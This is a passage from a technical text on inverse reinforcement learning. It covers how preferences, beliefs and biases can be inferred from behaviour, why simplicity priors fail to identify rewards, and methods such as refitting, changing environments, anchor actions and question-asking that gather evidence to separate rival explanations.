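### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent by five unknowns: its utilities $U$, its beliefs $b$, its type $Y$, its impatience $k$ and its noise $\sigma$. The type says whether the agent discounts hyperbolically and, if it does, whether it is naive or sophisticated about its future choices. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a limited range for each unknown and updates on the observed actions $a_{0:T}$:

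$$P(U,b,Y,k,\sigma \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid U,b,Y,k,\sigma)\,P(U,b,Y,k,\sigma)$$

The agents walk around a small town looking for lunch. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, the agent takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the more distant doughnut branch on the way. An agent that simply wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch.

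Some invented distances show what a learner can infer from this. Suppose that the nearer branch is three steps from the start, the other branch four and the café six. At the turning for the second branch, the doughnuts are one step away and the café three. Let a doughnut be worth $D$ and a meal at the café $V$. A naive hyperbolic discounter without noise sets out for the café and then gives in to temptation if

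$$\frac{V}{1+6k} > \frac{D}{1+3k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{D}{1+k} > \frac{V}{1+3k}$$

With $k = 1$, the café must be worth between 1.75 and 2 times as much as a doughnut. With $k = 2$, the range is 1.86 to 2.33, and below $k = 1/3$ no values explain the agent's behavior. The learner therefore infers that an agent that ate doughnuts prefers the café, but the strength of that preference depends on how impatient the agent is. The agent might also have chosen at random, or not have known that the nearer branch was open.

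In another episode, the agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second doughnut branch. A sophisticated agent might do this to keep away from temptation. But the route passes the noodle shop, which is closed, so the agent may have wanted noodles and been mistaken about the opening hours. The model allows for both explanations and infers the agent's preferences and beliefs together, because a high value for noodles helps explain the walk only if the agent believed the shop was open.

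In one case, the agent eats doughnuts in two episodes and goes to the café in another. A learner whose model excludes time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Under the joint model, the probability that the agent prefers the café is 0.59, and it rises if the learner assigns a lower prior probability to very noisy choices.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the town and showed them earlier trips suggesting that it liked the café. This group gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. Another 71 people, who did not know what the agent knew, wrote their own explanations, mostly about false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The three kinds of explanation they gave most often also ranked highest under the model.

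In the case with three episodes, 54% of 50 people thought that the agent preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but with 50 people the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 68%, which includes both the model's answer and an even split. The result is better evidence that people don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most, since about half of them didn't think the agent preferred the place it chose most often.

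Human judgement is also a limited standard. Agreement with it shows that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but people might be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their model's task was also made easier by a short list of possible biases that included the right one.

### One policy, many planners

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one might let the learner consider every possible agent model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong. They call a rule that turns any reward function into a policy a planner. It is an agent model with all its settings filled in. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ form a planner-reward pair, and the pair is compatible with the agent's policy $\pi$ if

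$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the learner knows the whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. Even so, many pairs of agent model and reward are compatible with that policy. The table shows five for the agent that set out for the café and ended up with doughnuts.

| The agent | Planner | Reward function | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Naive hyperbolic discounting | The café is worth more than doughnuts | Steer it past the doughnut shop |
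| Is perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Leave it alone |
| Always does its worst | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Prevent everything it tries to do |
| Has no preferences | Follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
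| Gives in to temptation, with all signs reversed | Naive hyperbolic discounting that seeks the lowest reward | The café is worse than doughnuts, and both are bad | Keep it away from both, especially the café |

A planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$ produces $\pi$ under every reward function, so the policy does not rule out any reward function.

This ambiguity is much worse than the one that remains when the learner knows the planner. In that case, the candidate reward functions differed only by a potential, and seeing how the walker responded to a landslide on the path could distinguish them. Here, the policy already includes what the agent would do after a landslide, and every planner-reward pair in the table produces that same policy, so observing the agent's response would not distinguish the pairs.

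A helper cannot guarantee low regret by being cautious either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem, proved by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. For example, if the helper must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the agent, the wrong choice can leave the agent worse off by as much as 2. If the helper tosses a coin instead, the agent can still lose 1 on average, which is half of that maximum.

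### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument about the agent with no preferences has two steps. A program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. A program for the policy becomes an explanation without preferences if we add a short instruction to ignore the reward. Writing $p_\pi$ for the planner that always returns $\pi$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the lengths of the two instructions, we get

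$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\leq\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every compatible pair $(p,R)$. The empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation there is. The same holds for the perfectly rational agent and the one that always does its worst.

This does not yet show that a preference for simplicity leads the learner astray. For that, the intended pair, the one that people would consider reasonable, has to be noticeably longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann state this only as a conjecture, and give three reasons for it:

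- The pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between individuals, and some people change their minds after hearing the other side. A reasonable pair must take a position on all these questions.
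- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that the intended pair is complicated, but a person's behaviour is complicated too, so the pair's length should be compared with that of the shortest program for that behaviour. If the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is through their real wants and biases, the empty explanation is that program plus the extra instruction. A simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each additional bit, so a 20-bit instruction would make the empty explanation about a million times less probable.

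Another problem with the argument is that it would seem to make simplicity useless in physics too, which few people conclude. Any history of the universe fits an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens next. However, a physicist who can predict the result of every possible experiment has little left to find out. A learner that knows the agent's whole policy can already predict everything the agent would do, but it still has to decide which parts of the policy are mistakes.

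The intended pair also specifies how far each action falls short of what the agent wants, which a program that reproduces the behaviour need not do. Unless this extra information follows from the behaviour by some simple rule, the pair must be longer than the shortest such program. That program might be something like a simulation of a brain, with no part labelled as the reward. The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven.

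The argument about reversed signs is stronger because it does not need the conjecture. "Take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally long instructions, and reversing the signs in a reward function barely changes its length. So even if the intended pair were the shortest of all, a pair with the opposite reward function would be about as short. These comparisons depend on the programming language, and one could invent a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is intended.

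Other measures of simplicity have not solved the problem. Penalizing running time doesn't disfavor the empty explanation, because ignoring the reward takes no time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a learner could still explain half of the situations with a planner that ignores the reward and the other half with a reward for whatever the agent does.

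Looking inside the agent might help identify its preferences when several explanations fit its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand against an unusually confident opponent. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. She calls in both cases, but if her internal program computes her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it exceeds one half, she appears to want the money. This inference works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain.

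Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions. One might be that people usually try to get what they want. This would rule out the agents that choose what they want least, but not the perfectly rational agent that wants to do whatever it does.

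### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two sets of assumptions that might be enough for a learner in practice. Both assume that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough by itself, because an agent that plans consistently could be maximising the true reward or minimising its opposite. One set therefore adds that the learner knows the agent's reward function in some tasks, while the other adds that the agent is close to optimal.

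One method uses a neural network as the planner. The network's layers imitate the repeated calculation of action values, but training can change the details of that calculation. The learner adjusts the network until it reproduces the agent's actions while the rewards are fixed, and adjusts the rewards while the network is fixed.

With known rewards for 7,000 tasks, the learner trained the network on those tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. With no known rewards, it first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the actual agent's behavior.

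The tasks were mazes of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated agents were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. An overconfident agent overestimates how likely its moves are to have their usual result, so it walks too close to danger. Each agent also had a noisy version that made softmax choices. Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan collected.

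| Learner | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noisy optimality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns the planner without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming noisy optimality, by 10 percentage points with known rewards and 7 without. Without known rewards, almost all of the advantage came from agents that had no noise. On noisy agents the learner was only one point better, and on the noisy naive agent it was slightly worse (76% against 77%). It seems mainly to have learned whether the agents were noisy. With known rewards, it scored 99% on the noisy naive agent, so in that case it did correct for the bias.

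Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed, because replacing an exact planner with a network reduces accuracy. For agents without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed the agents were optimal beat both learned planners by about 9 points. But the exact planner failed on most of the noisy agents, so the learned planners did better overall.

Without the initial training on optimal agents, the learner collected only 2.6% of the possible reward, although it predicted the agents' actions better than any other method. In mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 69% of actions correctly, compared with 61% with the initial training. The exact planner matched only about a quarter of the actions of agents without noise, yet it recovered 96% of the reward. Accuracy is a poor guide here partly because a maze often has several equally good moves. The comparison also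 shows that a false reward function can still predict actions relatively well when the surroundings change.

In these simulations, the learner saw the agent's complete policy in 8,000 mazes. People probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would weaken the assumption that both sets share. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning the planner freely and relying on known human biases. Kim and colleagues' model of pedestrians and drivers is an example, since it learns the mix of planning depths but assumes they all serve one reward. They base this assumption on an earlier experiment in which a mixture of such strategies fitted people's choices better than any single one.

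### Learning rewards directly from examples

If the learner has tasks with known rewards, it may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Each training example contains recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. For a new task, the network predicts the reward of any state from the behaviour alone.

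They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions approach the average reward given the behaviour. If two thirds of the people who make a certain gesture value coffee at 3 and the rest value it at 0, the network will predict 2 from the gesture. This is the best estimate for a helper trying to maximise expected reward, and no method could distinguish the two groups by the gesture alone.

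On the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the method came close to the maximum score and matched or beat the learned planner for every type of agent. It used 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that it did better because it didn't have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the arm in the recordings only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the recordings made no progress. In another test, the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The network could learn to reverse such errors, whereas a learner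 that assumed the arm was competent would have inferred the wrong goal.

This is possible because the learner can use the examples with known rewards to work out what the arm's movements mean. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it could not get this kind of information from behaviour alone. The learner may need many such examples. In a version of the task where the recorded arm circled the wrong place, the network scored 78% after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong places.

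The guarantee also requires the behaviour in new tasks to come from the same distribution as in training. Researchers can arrange this for a simulated arm. With people, they could assign goals and record what the participants do, but someone pursuing an assigned goal may plan more carefully than someone deciding whether to have another drink. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to cases where the rewards themselves have to be estimated, as they nearly always would be for human values.

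### The smoker and what counts as a preference

Bob, the smoker from the section on judging a good fit, shows what is at stake when nobody knows the reward. Suppose that he accepts 95% of the cigarettes he is offered. Let $v$ be how much he values smoking compared with not smoking. Let $h$ stand for everything else that leads him to smoke, such as craving or denial. If both add to the log-odds of accepting a cigarette, his behaviour reveals only their sum:

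$$v + h = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

Bob may value smoking at $v = 2.94$ and have no bias ($h = 0$), or he may dislike it ($v = -1$) and have a bias of $h = 3.94$. Changing the price or offering him a treatment separates these explanations only if $v$ and $h$ respond differently. In Bob's case they do not, so Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even perfect prediction would not determine his values. They argue that a machine that avoided encouraging his habit would not be paternalistic, because it would not be imposing someone else's values on him.

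Paul Samuelson's economic theory of revealed preference derives preferences from choices by assuming that the choices are rational. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern of choice. Bob's preference would then be the sum, 2.94, and there would be no further fact about how it divides into $v$ and $h$. The different planner-reward pairs would describe the same person in different ways.

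This view has advantages. The sum is all that an economist needs to predict how many cigarettes Bob will accept under the same conditions. The view also prevents other people from overruling his choices by claiming to know what he really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a reasonable approximation, but they object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that someone wanted to fail. They also mention manipulative advertising. If it leads people to buy a product, a learner that treats purchases as preferences will infer that they like the product, and a machine designed to satisfy them will have a reason to show more advertisements.

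The strict view also has trouble when choices conflict. If a hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes the smaller one, both choices reveal a preference, and a helper has to decide which to respect. The visitor to the closed café is another problem for the strict view. Most economists would say that she wanted coffee and was wrong about the opening hours. That explanation separates what she wanted from what made her act, which is the same kind of separation that the strict view rejects in Bob's case.

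Relying on choices made after long reflection is a compromise between these views. A learner would still have to predict behaviour, but only the choices a person would make after such reflection. Suppose that after a year of careful thought, Bob would accept only 27% of the cigarettes he is offered, which corresponds to log-odds of −1. If reflection removes his bias completely, he values smoking at −1.

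That conclusion assumes that reflection removes all of the bias and adds no new errors. If it removes only half, then $v + h/2 = -1$, and together with the first equation this gives $v = -4.9$. Reflection might also introduce errors. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change people's judgements about their own values, so Bob's answer after a year could depend on which arguments he heard first. Deciding which kind of reflection counts is another normative assumption. It may be easier to defend than the assumption that every cigarette Bob smokes is a considered choice, because he could help choose the conditions for reflection.

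Reflective choices are also rare and slow to collect, and Steinhardt and Evans consider turning the idea into a safe and practical algorithm an unsolved problem. A learner might need only a few reflective choices. It could treat them as tasks with known rewards, as in the maze experiments, and use them to learn how the same person's everyday choices depart from their values. This would work only if the person's biases were much the same in reflective and everyday choices.

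## Collecting evidence that separates rival explanations

Several agent models often fit the same record of behavior equally well, and a longer record of the same kind will not distinguish between them. The analyst can still find out how much the choice of model matters, then look for an observation that the models predict differently.

### Refitting under each plausible model

A sensitivity check needs no new data. The analyst refits the reward function under every agent model that seems plausible and compares the results. The table shows this comparison for the student from the section on planning horizons, who studies half the time at a cost of 1 for a reward ten steps away. It also lists each fitted model's prediction for a shorter delay.

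| Agent model | Inferred reward | Studies, 10 steps | Studies, 5 steps | Studies, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1.11 | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.87 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 1$ | 11 | 50% | 70% | 99% |
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1,024 | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

All four fits imply that the student values the reward more than they dislike the hour of study. They must, because a delay can only reduce a reward's weight. But they disagree about how much more. The first two models imply that the student would not give up 5 units to have the reward immediately, and the other two imply that the student would. Any of the four is enough to tell whether the student cares about the result, but deciding how much of the student's money to spend on a tutor requires more evidence.

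Comparing decisions in this way is safer than comparing the reward numbers themselves, which also change in scale with the assumed noise level.

The check covers only the models that the analyst thought of. All four rows assume that the student knows when the reward will come and was free to relax, so their agreement is not evidence for either assumption. Adding every conceivable model would not help, because no conclusion about the student's preferences would hold under all the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The analyst has to justify the choice of models with knowledge about people that the record does not contain.

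### Changing the delay

The models make the same prediction when the reward comes after ten steps but different predictions when it comes after five, so the obvious next step is to observe the student in the five-step case. If the student then studies on 67 of 100 occasions, that result is more than 150 times as probable under a discount factor of 0.9 as under 0.99, and practically impossible under 0.5.

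The best observation to collect depends on which rival explanations are left. A delay of five steps does little to separate exponential discounting at 0.9 from hyperbolic discounting, because the two predictions are only three percentage points apart. If the student is in fact hyperbolic, the record would need about 1,400 occasions on average to favour that model by 20 to 1, compared with about 21 at a delay of one step.

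The test works only if the delay is all that changes. A student who has not heard that the reward now comes sooner will keep studying half the time, and the learner will infer almost perfect patience. Asking the student when they expect the reward would reveal the problem. An exam five days away may also feel more important than one ten days away, which would change the reward along with the delay.

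### Watching the same preferences in two environments

The same idea helps separate reward functions that fit equally well under a correct agent model. In the walker's case, let $a$ be the reward for the first step and $b$ the reward for the viewpoint. Observing the walker while the path is open shows only that $a + 0.9b = 0.9$, but once the landslide makes the path a dead end, the log-odds of setting off equal $a$ alone.

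Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved a general version in 2021. If a learner knows a softmax agent's full policy in two environments with sufficiently different transitions, it can recover the reward function up to a constant. The reason follows from potential-based shaping. A false reward function that fits in both environments must differ from the true one by a potential $h_1$ in the first and by a potential $h_2$ in the second, so for every state and action

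$$\gamma \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,h_1(s') - h_1(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,h_2(s') - h_2(s)$$

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, this gives $SA$ equations for $2S$ unknowns. Setting both potentials to the same constant always solves them, and the environments are different enough if these are the only solutions. In 2022, Paul Rolland and colleagues stated this kind of requirement as a condition on the rank of a matrix, for several experts who share a reward function but act in different environments.

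An environment can pass that test and still be useless in practice. Suppose the landslide diverts the walker on only 1% of trips. The equations still have a unique solution, but the two explanations predict rates that differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it would take roughly 900,000 observations to tell them apart. After a complete landslide, fewer than 90 are enough. Rawat and Rust cite a general result from 2024 by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, who showed that the rank condition is insufficient with finite data. They found that the error in the reward depends on how far apart the environments are, measured as an angle.

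Both identification results assume that the agent model is correct, so a learner with a wrong model can still infer the wrong preferences after observing two environments. If nobody tells the walker about the landslide, the walker will still set off 71% of the time, and a learner that assumes the walker knows will grow more confident that the first step is what attracts the walker. The result for several experts also assumes that they all want the same thing.

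A third environment offers some protection against a wrong agent model, because it leaves more equations than unknowns. If the path reaches the viewpoint with probability $q$, the log-odds of setting off should be $a + 0.9qb$, so the log-odds measured at $q = 0$, one half and 1 must lie on a straight line. If the middle point is well off the line, no reward function fits and the agent model is wrong. This test would still not detect the uninformed walker, who sets off at the same rate in all three environments and so also produces a straight line.

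### Letting the learner choose the environment

Someone who can easily rearrange the environment, but finds demonstrations hard to obtain, has to choose which arrangement to try next. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this choice. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a fixed list and records how the agent behaves there.

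The rule depends on how much the agent's behaviour in an environment would respond to a change in its rewards. For environment $P$, this is measured by a matrix $H_P$, the curvature of the best value the agent can achieve as a function of the reward weights. If $v$ is a direction in which the rewards could change, $v^\top H_P v$ is large when behaviour would respond strongly and zero when it would not respond at all. For example, the change that adds 0.9 to the walker's first step and subtracts 1 from the viewpoint has curvature 0 on the open path, so no number of walks there could reveal it. At the dead end, its curvature is 0.20 for a walker who likes the viewpoint.

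The learner adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used to get $H_k$, and then picks the environment with the largest

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P v}{v^\top H_k v}$$

This is the direction in which the learner would gain the most information from the environment relative to what it already knows. The matrices depend on the true rewards, so the learner has to use its current estimate of those rewards instead. It therefore first goes through the whole list in turn until the estimate is good enough to guide the choice.

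Villin and colleagues prove that, in the worst environment on the list, the loss from planning with the inferred rewards then shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the opening phase. For an environment not on the list, the bound has an extra term for reward directions that no listed environment reveals, and further demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

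They tested the rule on sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals. A version that skipped the opening phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as going through the list in turn did with 100. The version covered by the proof caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because a simulated agent that cannot reach any goal wanders at random if the open squares are all worth the same to it, so its wandering shows that they are. The dead end was informative about the walker for a similar reason.

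Choosing environments helped more when some environments on the list differed from one another much more than others did. In random problems of this kind, the loss in 1,000 new environments (in hundredths of a unit of reward) was 12.6 for choosing without the opening phase and 13.6 for choosing with it, compared with 19.6 for taking turns and 24.4 for staying in one environment. When all the environments were about equally different, choosing did only slightly better than taking turns (2.9 against 3.2). All the agents were simulated and made softmax choices with the noise level the learner assumed.

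An appendix relaxes that last assumption by allowing an agent to depart from the model as long as one reward function, close to the true one, explains its behaviour in every environment on the list. The learner then finds that nearby reward function, and the bound grows by a term proportional to the agent's own loss from behaving as it does. More demonstrations do not remove this term. The simplest case is a wrong noise level, which only rescales the inferred rewards. The bound on the agent's loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error.

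Most of the mistakes in earlier sections do not meet this condition. Suppose the student discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$ and values the reward at 11, while the learner assumes exponential discounting at 0.9. The learner infers a reward of 2.87 from the ten-step delay, 3.10 from the five-step delay and 6.11 from the one-step delay. No single reward explains all three, so the bound does not apply. An analyst who fits each environment separately will see that the estimates disagree and know that something in the agent model is wrong, but pooling the data into one estimate would hide the disagreement.

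### Actions with a known reward

Often nobody can change the environment, but outside knowledge about one action may then take the place of a second environment. In each state, the learner treats the reward of one action, called the anchor action, as known, usually as 0. Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* why fixing these rewards is enough to identify all the others, a result he credits to Magnac and Thesmar.

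Take a softmax agent with $\sigma = 1$. The logarithm of an action's probability is the value of that action minus the value of the state. If the anchor $a_s$ has a reward of 0, its value is just the discounted value of what follows, so

$$V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s') - \ln \pi(a_s \mid s)$$

The equation contains no unknown rewards, and it has exactly one solution. Once the learner has $V$, it can work out the reward of any action:

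$$r(s,a) = V(s) + \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The agent has to take the anchor action often enough for the learner to estimate its rate accurately. If the true rate is 1% and the learner estimates 2%, the learner will underestimate the value of everything else, relative to the anchor, by about 0.7 units.

The calculation fits the data perfectly even when the anchor is wrong. Suppose someone is reading a story in two episodes, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first episode is worth 0 to them and the finale is worth 1. Stopping before the first episode is worth 0, but stopping just before the finale is worth −1, because they would never find out how the story ends. This reader starts the story 73% of the time and, after the first episode, reads the finale 88% of the time. A learner that sets the reward for stopping to 0 in both places infers that the finale is worth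 2 and the first episode −0.9. If the publisher sells the first episode as a complete story, the reader will choose to read it half the time, but the learner predicts 29%.

The false anchor has shifted reward between the episodes by potential-based shaping, so further records of the same story would not reveal the error. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour, since some reward function with the anchor at 0 reproduces any softmax policy, but the model has excluded this reader's actual preferences. The damage comes from differences in the anchor's error between states. If the error is the same in every state of a problem that never ends, it is harmless because all the rewards shift by the same amount.

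van der Laan and colleagues suggest letting domain knowledge guide the choice, and give the example of an outside option that can reasonably have an immediate reward of 0. Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang did this in the 2026 study of serialised fiction mentioned in the section on beliefs, where the outside option is to stop reading. Zero is plausible for a reader who has lost interest. It is less so for one who stops at a cliffhanger, or whose evenings are sometimes full of better things to do.

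Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues estimated their model from the control group of a field experiment, and that it accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. They report the same for a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin. Predicting the treatment group's behaviour is much better evidence for a model than fitting more readers from the control group. How far it supports the zero depends on what the experiment changed. For some changes, such as a fixed bonus for each episode, every reward function that fits the control group makes the same prediction, so a model with a wrong anchor would have predicted the change just as accurately.

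### Asking about what a demonstration left out

Asking a person questions can provide evidence that their behaviour does not, but it is hard to know what to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control that distance.

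Their model makes the ambiguity exact. Each feature $i$ of a movement, such as its distance from the laptop, has a weight $\theta_i$ for how much the person cares about it and a number $\beta_i$ for how much attention they gave it. The probability of a demonstrated movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big\{\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big\}$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of the feature in the movement. The demonstrations reveal only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. Someone who cares a lot and attends little ($\theta = 2$, $\beta = 0.1$) moves the arm exactly like someone who cares little and attends fully ($\theta = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$). But if both give the laptop their full attention, the first person's movements change and the second person's do not.

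The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, comparing the variation with that in simulated movements, some of which optimise the feature and some of which ignore it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with those in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the person's reward weights significantly better than asking about random features or collecting more demonstrations.

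Showing a robot the right distance from a laptop may be beyond someone who has already struggled with it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers have the robot show two movements and ask which is better. The robot begins with a prior that is confident about the features the person taught well, flat on those they neglected and close to zero on those that seem irrelevant to the task. It then picks the pair of movements whose answer $q$ should tell it most about the weights $w$:

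$$I(w;q) = H(q) - E_w[H(q \mid w)]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A question scores well if the robot cannot predict the answer but could if it knew the weights. An analyst could use the same formula to choose which delay to test on the student. If discount factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5 are equally likely, one more observation at ten steps is expected to provide 0 bits of information, because all three models predict a rate of 50%. An observation at five steps is expected to provide 0.21 bits.

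The simulated tests used two scenes, one with a cup of coffee and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had 50,000 possible movements, and a simulated person gave 10 demonstrations before the questions began. When few questions were asked, the new prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with people, the prior and the explanation of what to focus on each significantly improved the recovered rewards, and each made the other more effective.

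The method replaces the old assumption about people with a new one, that a person told to think about the laptop will answer based on the laptop alone. The simulated person behaved exactly this way. A real person may choose the movement that goes closer to the laptop because it spills less coffee, and the robot will treat this as evidence that they want the arm near the laptop. Pairs of movements that differ in only one feature would prevent this, but the selection formula does not favour them because it treats the other features as having no effect on the answer. The robot also relies on a language model to judge which features are relevant. If the language model wrongly dismisses something the person cares about, the robot will start with a weight near zero for it and is unlikely to ask about it.

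### Keeping every reward function that fits

When the evidence runs out before the ambiguity does, the learner can report all the reward functions that remain. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from several people, none of whom needs to behave optimally. In place of a model of how each person errs, the analyst declares a limit $\varepsilon_k$ on how much reward person $k$ loses compared with the best policy. A reward function $r$ stays in the set if

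$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \leq \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the average discounted reward of policy $\pi$. To give the limits a fixed scale, the rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose the only choice is between coffee and tea, and let $\delta$ be the reward of coffee minus that of tea. One person orders coffee 70% of the time, so their average loss per order is $0.3\delta$ if coffee is better and $0.7|\delta|$ if tea is better. If the analyst assumes that this loss is at most 0.14, $\delta$ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.47. A second person orders coffee 90% of the time, and a limit of 0.09 on their loss allows values from −0.1 to 0.9. Together, the two limits leave −0.1 to 0.47. Coffee is probably better, but tea could still be slightly better.

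Adding a person never enlarges the set of reward functions, and the true one stays in the set if all the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues also prove that if some mixture of the observed people comes close to optimal behaviour, with small limits, then the truly optimal policy does nearly as well as possible under every reward function left in the set. They show that on such data two standard methods can keep an error of fixed size, however close the mixture comes to the optimum. One method sets each person's noise level in advance from the declared limit, and the other learns from a ranking of the people.

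They call the approach model-free, but the limits are themselves an assumption about the agents. If the true $\delta$ is 0.6, the first person loses 0.18 per order, and a declared limit of 0.14 excludes the true reward function. Nothing in the result would reveal the mistake. Even contradictory limits don't leave an empty set, because nobody loses anything under a reward function that values everything equally, so that function satisfies any limit. The analyst therefore needs independent evidence for the limits, such as a test of each person's skill.

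Taking the overlap makes sense when every constraint is correct. At most one of the rival agent models is right, so it is more cautious to keep every reward function that fits under at least one of them. For the student, the reward could then be anywhere in the refitted range from 1.11 to 1,024, until data from a second delay narrow it.

### Checking a claimed inference

How much of this evidence is needed depends on how the inferred preferences will be used. The questions below are ordered from the least demanding use to the most demanding, and each use also requires answers to all the earlier questions.

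*To predict what the agent will do in the same setting:*

1. Does the model predict new actions at least as well as a method that copies past behaviour without inferring any reward? If it does, the rewards can be false and the predictions still useful.

*To predict what the agent will do after a change:*

2. Where did the action set, the beliefs, the planning horizon, the pattern of error and any anchor come from? A record of what was on offer, or an answer from the agent, counts for more than a convention.
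3. Do the other plausible agent models, refitted to the same data, predict the same response to this particular change?
4. Has anyone observed the agent, or similar agents, after a comparable change that they knew about?

*To act on someone's behalf:*

5. What justifies treating some of the person's choices as mistakes? For the smoker who would refuse every treatment, behaviour alone cannot answer this.
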